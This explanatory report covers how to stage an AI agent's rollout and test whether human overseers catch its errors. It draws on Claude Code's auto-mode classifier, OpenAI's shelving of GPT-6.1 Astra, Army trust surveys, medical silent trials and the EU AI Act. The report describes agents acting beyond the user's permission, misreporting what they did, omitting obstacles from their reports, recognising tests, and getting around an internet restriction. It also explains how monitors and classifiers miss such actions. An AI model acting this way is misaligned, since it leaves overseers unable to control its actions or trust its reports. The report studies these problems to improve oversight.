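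Agents are easier to check in one respect, because confirming that an email went to the right client usually doesn't require judgement, while deciding whether advice was too flattering requires some. The email agent's team can compare ratings with the mail system's records, which OpenAI couldn't do for most conversations.

Rollback protects agent users less well than chatbot users. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, and people's next conversations then used that model. Replacing a faulty email agent stops further mistakes but doesn't recall the messages it has already sent.

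### What happened to OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its reviews. It also planned to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase "in some cases" and give feedback before a release.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI introduced the alpha phase. The news site NeuronFeed reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before the release of GPT-5.5, but these were partners chosen by the company, not users who signed up. There is better evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model partly because the model didn't always report its actions accurately. That is consistent with OpenAI's promise, but doesn't show that the company followed the review process it announced in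 2025.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In 2026, Anthropic used approval data to redesign how people supervise its coding agent. Claude Code asked for permission before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many requests. Some users avoided the requests by switching off all permission checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

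Auto mode hands many of the approvals to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The agent doesn't need the classifier's approval to read and search files, because this changes nothing, or to edit files in the user's project, because the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to the classifier.

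The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the same information again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier to keep the agent from talking it into a bad decision. Human overseers do see such explanations, and participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted most of the faulty plans, perhaps because the plans were clearly written.

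When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. These requests have a quite different meaning from the routine ones behind the 93% approval rate, so a team that adopts a similar design should start a new series of approval rates.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

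| Measure | Test set | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real actions from staff use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Although the classifier's threshold moves towards approval, the classifier also gets better at telling overeager actions from safe ones, with d′ (the sensitivity measure from the seeded-error tests) rising from about 2.9 to 3.6.

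The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

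Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks when harmful actions are rare. If 100,000 actions reached the classifier and one in 1,000 were harmful, then at the measured rates it would block 83 of the 100 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Only about one block in six would be justified. A person who had to review all these blocks might soon start overruling them without much thought. In auto mode, a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent finds another way.

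Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. It also warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic later made auto mode the default, so careful users now have to opt in to approving actions themselves. Whether they should do so depends on how many of the same 52 actions they would have missed, which Anthropic doesn't report.

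The email agent's team could make that comparison by giving the same seeded errors to its employees and to a classifier. If employees miss 40% and the classifier misses 17%, the classifier is the better check on those errors. Using both would let through about 7% (0.4 × 0.17) if their misses were unrelated. The true figure would probably be higher, because both may miss the same errors, and employees may read less carefully once they know that software has already checked a request.

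### What an approval rate of 93% means

The 93% approval rate doesn't show that people approved anything they should have refused, because nearly all the requests may have been reasonable.

Suppose that users answer 10,000 requests, ten of which are harmful, and approve 93% of them. The 700 requests they refuse could include all ten harmful requests or none of them, so the miss rate (the share of harmful requests approved) could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

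Anthropic later reported a refusal rate of 3% for single actions in Claude Code. The difference from the earlier figure does not necessarily show that people had begun to pay less attention, because the two figures may cover different kinds of requests and different users, and the agent may have improved in the meantime.

Anthropic's argument for auto mode applies even if users review every request carefully. With a 93% approval rate, users answer about 14 requests for each one they refuse. If software can catch most of the dangerous actions with far fewer interruptions, that is a good reason to use it. The approval rate is evidence of how much work supervision takes, but a team needs other evidence to decide whether removing that work is safe.

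### What a browser agent's preview contributed

Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers. It wanted their opinions of the product, but it also wanted them to expose problems that its own tests couldn't reproduce, so that it could use those problems as new test material.

The pilot stayed at 1,000 users for three weeks. Even three weeks without an incident would have been weak evidence that the agent could resist attacks. If attackers reached one user in 10,000 each week, there would be about a 74% chance that no one in the pilot would encounter an attack. An agent with no defences would probably have seemed safe, and its users might all have been satisfied.

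When Anthropic later let the agent act without approval, the evidence it published came from deliberate attack tests, which satisfied users couldn't have replaced.

OpenAI also builds tests from real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, has a section on hallucinations in cases that users flagged. In another section, OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating staff use of Codex. The email agent's team could do the same on a small scale by turning each employee error report into a test that every new version has to pass.

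### When staff use revealed new failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal rollout that the company had paused. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it tended to keep trying, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Staff use revealed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered.

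OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model retained instructions less well during long tasks, and trained it to retain them better. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI gave users a better view of what the agent had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

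The monitor addresses a weakness of ordinary approval requests. Each step of a long task can look acceptable even if the user would never have agreed to the overall result. An employee might approve exporting contacts in the morning and uploading a file in the afternoon, without realising that the file contains the contacts. The email agent's team should therefore include a few harmful sequences among its seeded errors, as well as single bad actions.

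Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low severity, but it doesn't give a catch rate. The test was also fairly easy in one way, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with the same failures in mind. A limited group of staff then used the model for several weeks without a serious circumvention, which is some further evidence that the safeguards work, but only for that group.

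OpenAI restored limited internal access and then worked on reducing unnecessary interruptions. This is a sensible order for most rollouts. The first safeguards were deliberately strict and probably annoyed people, and their complaints could help OpenAI decide which interruptions to remove.

Releasing an agent to staff first limits the number of users, but it doesn't always keep the harm small or inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems came largely from internal evaluations, not customer use. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

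### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after concluding that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The level describes what a model can do, so high user ratings do not affect it.

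OpenAI first gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers.

Giving others access within days leaves little time to learn from the first group, so OpenAI also relied on safeguards that kept working after release. Its monitoring system checks for signs that an agent is acting outside the user's instructions and can pause or end the activity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

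### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it wouldn't. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The model sometimes acted without the user's permission and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests.

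Users might well have preferred the new model. Jain said that it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and ITPro quotes her as describing a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Users would probably rate a persistent agent as easier to use than one that keeps stopping to ask, at least until they learned that it had gone out of scope to finish a task. They would also interrupt it less if they thought the work was going well.

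Dishonest reports also make people worse at supervising. Suppose employees overseeing the email agent catch 80% of its harmful actions when its report is accurate, but only 20% when the report leaves out the problem. If 5% of reports leave out the problem, employees catch 77% of harmful actions. If a new version leaves it out of 30% of reports, they catch 62%, even though they are just as careful as before. Their trust ratings might even rise, because they would hear about fewer problems. The team should therefore repeat the seeded-error test whenever it changes the model behind the agent.

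The press accounts of the decision don't include figures for how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work or exceeded its permissions, and they don't mention any test with outside users. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will forgo a planned release because of an agent's behaviour, but it gives other developers no figure to use as a limit.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, after a different model got around a restriction on internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Fast detection helps less if the response is slow, so a rollout team should time its emergency stop from the first alert until the agent stops.

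### Releases from October to December 2026

In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software, to developers and several groups of paying users. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to admit when something has blocked its work. OpenAI had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over these two qualities, though its comparison for Terra is with an older and weaker model.

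Terra's results also show why a team should test an agent with the settings its users will have. On OpenAI's set of prompts designed to cause errors, Terra made errors on 16.7% of them at the lowest reported level of reasoning effort and 4.3% at the highest. If the email agent's team tested it at the highest level but released it at a low one to save money, users could see nearly four times as many errors on requests of this kind as the team found in testing.

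OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had cut off its most capable models' internet access and then resumed training them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

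OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which did worse on one aspect of reporting than the version already on sale. The two decisions could still be consistent, because GPT-6.2 may have been far better than GPT-6.1 on that aspect, and its other improvements may have outweighed the decline. Without figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or OpenAI accepted a compromise.

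The same safety report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when someone was testing it. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use, so good results before a release are less reassuring and evidence from real use matters more. But people can't report an obstacle that the agent never mentioned, so a developer also needs to compare the agent's reports with independent records of what it did.

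How often an agent consults its overseer also depends on its developer's instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes instructions that OpenAI suggests. Under these instructions, the model makes reasonable, reversible assumptions and keeps working. It asks the user when the scope of the task changes substantially, when something blocks it, or when the user has to make a decision, and it checks before irreversible or destructive actions. Two products built on the same model could therefore have very different numbers of requests, so these numbers wouldn't show which model or group of overseers was better.

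Developers can also stage a release for reasons other than safety. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary chat went to paying users first in late November, with no date for people on the free plan. This may simply reflect the cost of running the model. Expanding access from paying to free users is a safety gate only if someone has decided what evidence would stop the expansion.

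### No published trust thresholds

None of these accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic includes a threshold that had to be met before a wider release, whether for users' trust scores, approval rates or the share of errors that overseers caught. The companies may have such thresholds internally, and other developers may publish theirs.

Most of what OpenAI publishes is about the model. It sets capability thresholds, such as the Critical level for cybersecurity, and has an online hub with results on hallucinations and resistance to misuse. *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, in Tom's Guide, quotes the company as saying these results are "one part" of its decisions about safety and deployment. The results don't show whether people can supervise an agent built on the model.

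A minimum trust score would do little to fill that gap, and a minimum user satisfaction score would not have stopped the GPT-4o update. It would be more useful for developers to publish how many seeded errors overseers caught, how many people were tested, and how common the errors were.

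## Operator trust in defence testing, medicine and EU law

Armed forces and hospitals often need formal approval before using a new system, so they have had to work out how to test equipment together with its operators. They collect much the same evidence as the email agent's team, sometimes more systematically. EU law will also require human oversight of some AI systems, but probably not of an ordinary email agent.

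### Linking opinions to behaviour in defence tests

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced frameworks for testing an AI model, the way people work with it, its connections to other equipment and its use in realistic operations. Later that year, the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set out policy and procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

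Under the department's framework on people, called human systems integration, testers should observe, survey and interview operators, then link each operator's results to one another and to the outcome of the mission. Researchers call this combination of methods triangulation.

Linking each employee's survey answers to their error results matters because separate totals don't show whether the people who trust the agent are the ones missing errors. Suppose the email agent's team shows one seeded error to each of 100 employees. Sixty report high trust in the agent, and 40 miss the error. If the trust survey was anonymous, anywhere from none to 40 of the trusting employees could have missed it. If none did, everyone who missed the error already had doubts, and the approval screen may not have shown them enough. If 40 did, two thirds of the trusting employees missed the error, and the team should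 find out whether they had stopped looking. The team can link the results without names, using the codes that replace them in the logs.

An interview can explain a decision that other records leave unclear. An employee who approved a bad deletion in four seconds might say that the screen cut off the subject line, or that she was rushing to a meeting. The team could fix the screen, but to help with the rush it would need to reduce the number of requests.

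The framework covers trust, usability and workload. Each is easier to interpret when the team knows how the task turned out:

| Rating | If the task went well | If the task went badly |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The trust may be justified | The operator may have stopped checking |
| Low trust | The operator may be checking more than she needs to | The distrust may be justified |
| Low usability | The operator may have made up for a poor design by working harder | The design may have caused the failure |
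| Low workload | The agent may have needed little help | The operator may have done too little supervision |

Over many tasks, a team can check whether people who report low workload also miss more errors. It can collect the ratings with existing questionnaires, such as TOAST for trust.

The framework also calls for representative users instead of hand-picked crews. A hand-picked crew may be so skilled that it works around a confusing control without noticing. Keen volunteers can similarly make a product look easier to use than it is. For the email agent, a representative group would include people who skipped the introduction and people with hundreds of unread messages.

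### The Army's trust surveys

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army programme to measure soldiers' trust in armed drones, four-legged robots and AI planning software. The programme collected data from 114 soldiers at six increasingly realistic events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
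| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four systems, handled them and heard why some had failed | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and robot | After using them |
| Mock battles | 18 | Used systems from several vendors over three weeks, by day and night | Before training, after training and after two levels of mission |
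| Engineering event | 23 | Used a robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before training, after training and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone or fired a robot's weapon | Before training, after training and after hands-on use |

Surveying soldiers between training and use separates the instructor's effect on trust from the machine's. If trust rises during training and falls after the first mission, the training may have overstated what the machine can do. Only three of the Army's events allowed this comparison. The email agent's team could likewise ask its trust questions before and after the introductory demonstration, and again after the first week.

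The live-fire event directly tested calibration. The researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones had different levels of success, so trust should have ended up highest in the group with the most successful drone. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers who had trained on it completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data and don't report trust scores, so we don't know whether the soldiers' trust followed the drones' performance.

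### What went wrong with the Army's questionnaire

The programme's researchers used published trust questionnaires but also wrote their own, because they thought general questions missed what matters about a weapon in battle. They consulted experienced soldiers and asked respondents, among other things, whether they would prefer the AI or a human "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire. The questionnaire mixed five-point ratings, true-or-false questions and short answers.

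The researchers then ran a factor analysis on data from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the engineering event, and extracted four factors. The first three covered whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, negligence or danger, and how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth was odd because it contained positive questions about trust that were negatively related to it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once.

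The sample may also be part of the problem. The three events involved 67 soldiers, which is few for a four-factor analysis, and the soldiers used different devices in different settings. A larger study of one device might produce clearer factors from the same questions. But the questionnaire's total score was not yet safe to use in a decision, even though people with relevant expertise had helped write it.

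The same thing could easily happen to a product team that writes its own trust survey in an afternoon. An employee who finds the agent's replies polite but inaccurate has no good way to rate the statement "The agent writes accurate and polite replies." The team could ask five employees to explain each new question in their own words, then rewrite any question they understand differently.

The Army kept published scales alongside its new questions, as the email agent's survey does, so it can still use those scales if the new questions fail.

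### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals can test an AI system on real patients before any clinician relies on it. In a silent trial, the system runs as patients arrive, but clinicians don't see its predictions, so it can't affect care.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, have an obstruction. The researchers measured its accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random infant with an obstruction than to one without. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.90 before the trial but 0.50 during it.

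The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data. If the hospital had gone straight to a normal pilot, clinicians would have seen worthless predictions from a model with excellent test results.

The email agent's team could run a silent trial with a few hundred subscribers who agree to it. The agent would read their incoming mail and propose drafts and deletions, while software blocked every action and hid every proposal from the subscribers. If a subscriber later replied to a message the agent had proposed deleting, the team would have found a probable error without the subscriber losing any mail. Summer Yue might have learned from such a trial that an agent she trusted in a test inbox would behave differently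 in her real one.

At 20 proposals a day each, 200 people would produce 4,000 in one day. The team would need about 3,000 harmless proposals in a row to put the agent's error rate below one in 1,000, so one day could provide enough. But someone would have to judge the proposals, and what the subscriber did isn't always the right answer.

Silent trials work better for predictions than for long tasks. If an agent's email isn't actually sent, no reply arrives, so the team can't see what the agent would have done next. The team could continue such tasks in a simulated inbox, though this would make the trial less realistic.

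A silent trial also provides no evidence about trust or oversight, because nobody is overseeing the system. Researchers have sometimes neglected human factors even when planning the step after the trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what clinicians found in practice, and the studies included relatively little discussion of how people would use the system. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, but a collaboration called Project CANAIRI is developing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

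### DECIDE-AI and the first clinical use

Once clinicians can see the system's advice, researchers have to study the clinicians as well. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, sets out what the first small studies at this stage should report. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it through a consensus process with 151 experts in 18 countries. They compare this stage to the early phases of drug trials, which look for safety problems before a large trial measures the benefit.

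DECIDE-AI has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Several concern the people who use the system:

- how the researchers recruited and trained users, and how much experience those users had
- how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds
- how usable the system was, according to a recognised standard
- how users' performance changed with experience
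- errors by the software, the hardware or the users, including their causes and any effect on patients

An approval rate doesn't show why users departed from the advice, so it helps to ask them. Suppose employees refuse 40 of the email agent's proposals. If they give "wrong client" as the reason for 30 of them, the agent needs work, but if the reason is "I'd rather write this one myself", the agent may have done nothing wrong. An optional one-line comment field after each refusal would be enough to tell these cases apart, though busy employees may leave it blank.

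The team could also easily copy the learning-curve item by comparing how many seeded errors employees catch in their first ten sessions and after their fiftieth. An increase would suggest that they are learning the agent's weaknesses, and a decrease would suggest that their attention is fading.

According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, experts considered including user trust in DECIDE-AI but left it out because there is no commonly accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. That was reasonable for a minimum checklist, since requiring a score would have encouraged researchers to make up their own questionnaires. Anyone who wants to make a trust score a condition for release may face the same problem.

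Vasey and colleagues state explicitly that following the guideline doesn't make a study good. A paper can report every item in the guideline and still describe a badly designed trial.

### Good models and poor results

Measuring a system and its users together can reverse a conclusion based on the system alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in 2026, language models working alone on medical scenarios identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step, such as what kind of care to seek, in 56.3%. When members of the public used the same models, they identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than a control group.

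Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The researchers recommend systematic tests with human users before public release. Simulated users also performed poorly in Wang and Hu's reliance experiment.

The participants weren't clinicians, who would probably describe symptoms better and recognise a poor answer more often, so the study doesn't show how doctors would use or override the same models. But the public is the more relevant comparison for a consumer agent, because most subscribers to an email agent won't be trained to supervise it.

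Formal approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has run such a test either. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The analysts could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective clinical trials, and only 12 had posted results. Some makers may have run smaller studies without registering them, and a low-risk device may not need a trial. But a rollout team shouldn't assume that medicine routinely meets the standard its guidelines describe.

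### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its detailed oversight duties only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that answers ordinary email is unlikely to be high-risk, but it probably would be if the company sold it as a tool for filtering job applications.

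Article 14 applies to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

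Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since an employee who knows about automation bias can still approve the fortieth request of the day without reading it. A seeded-error test would be much better evidence that oversight is effective, although Article 14 doesn't require one.

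Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must tell affected workers before introducing a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, so a team can't protect overseers' privacy by deleting those logs every week.

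Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release, with a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data that deployers supply. If the email agent were high-risk, the company would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, because it built the agent and its own employees use it.

None of these articles sets a minimum trust score, approval rate or share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but lets them choose suitable ones. A company could therefore set a rollout gate requiring overseers to catch 80% of seeded errors and use the result as evidence, but it couldn't cite the Act as the source of the 80% figure.

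An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to prepare. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 (European Outdoor Group, *AI Omnibus Act enters into force*, 2026).

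### What commercial agents can borrow

Medicine's sequence of stages fits commercial agents fairly well. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends it for agents that help examine tissue samples. After validation, the agent runs silently on live work, and human-factors tests check whether users understand its controls or suffer from automation bias and alert fatigue. If the results meet the success criteria, a pilot begins in which people explicitly approve the agent's actions, the agent has limited privileges, and staff have a tested way to work without it. After full release, the hospital monitors errors, approval rates and the agent's use of tools. The paper recommends this sequence but does not test it. The email agent's team could still adopt each step with little change.

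The team would find the operators' training harder to copy. The Army trained soldiers on each new system before the mock battles, and the AI Act will require training for people who oversee high-risk systems in an organisation. But a subscriber can switch on an email agent in a minute and never open the instructions, so results from trained testers would be too optimistic as a guide to the public's experience. The team could make people practise on an invented inbox with a few planted errors before they can turn on auto-approve, although some would rush through the exercise.

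Many medical systems also have one fixed task. The hydronephrosis model is used to answer a single question, and doctors can often find out later whether it was right. The email agent writes to clients, rearranges meetings and deletes messages, and subscribers will ask for things the team never considered. People who catch bad deletions may not notice a tactless reply, so the team has to test the riskiest actions separately and keep requiring approval for those it hasn't tested.

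Commercial agents also change much faster. DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report every modification during a study, including its date, the reason for it and any change in the results. The pathology recommendations advise hospitals to consider validating a system again after a change to its model, prompts, permissions or interface. The schedule for the email agent's 200 employees takes seven weeks, including the seeded errors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a team that adopted each new model immediately could finish a stage just as its results went out of date.

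The team can keep the same model throughout a stage, except for urgent security fixes, and then run a shorter check before switching to a new version. It could have the new version process a stored set of messages from consenting employees overnight, with every action blocked, and repeat the concentrated seeded-error test with a few dozen people the next day. If the new version makes more harmful proposals or people catch fewer of them, the team can keep the old model while it investigates.
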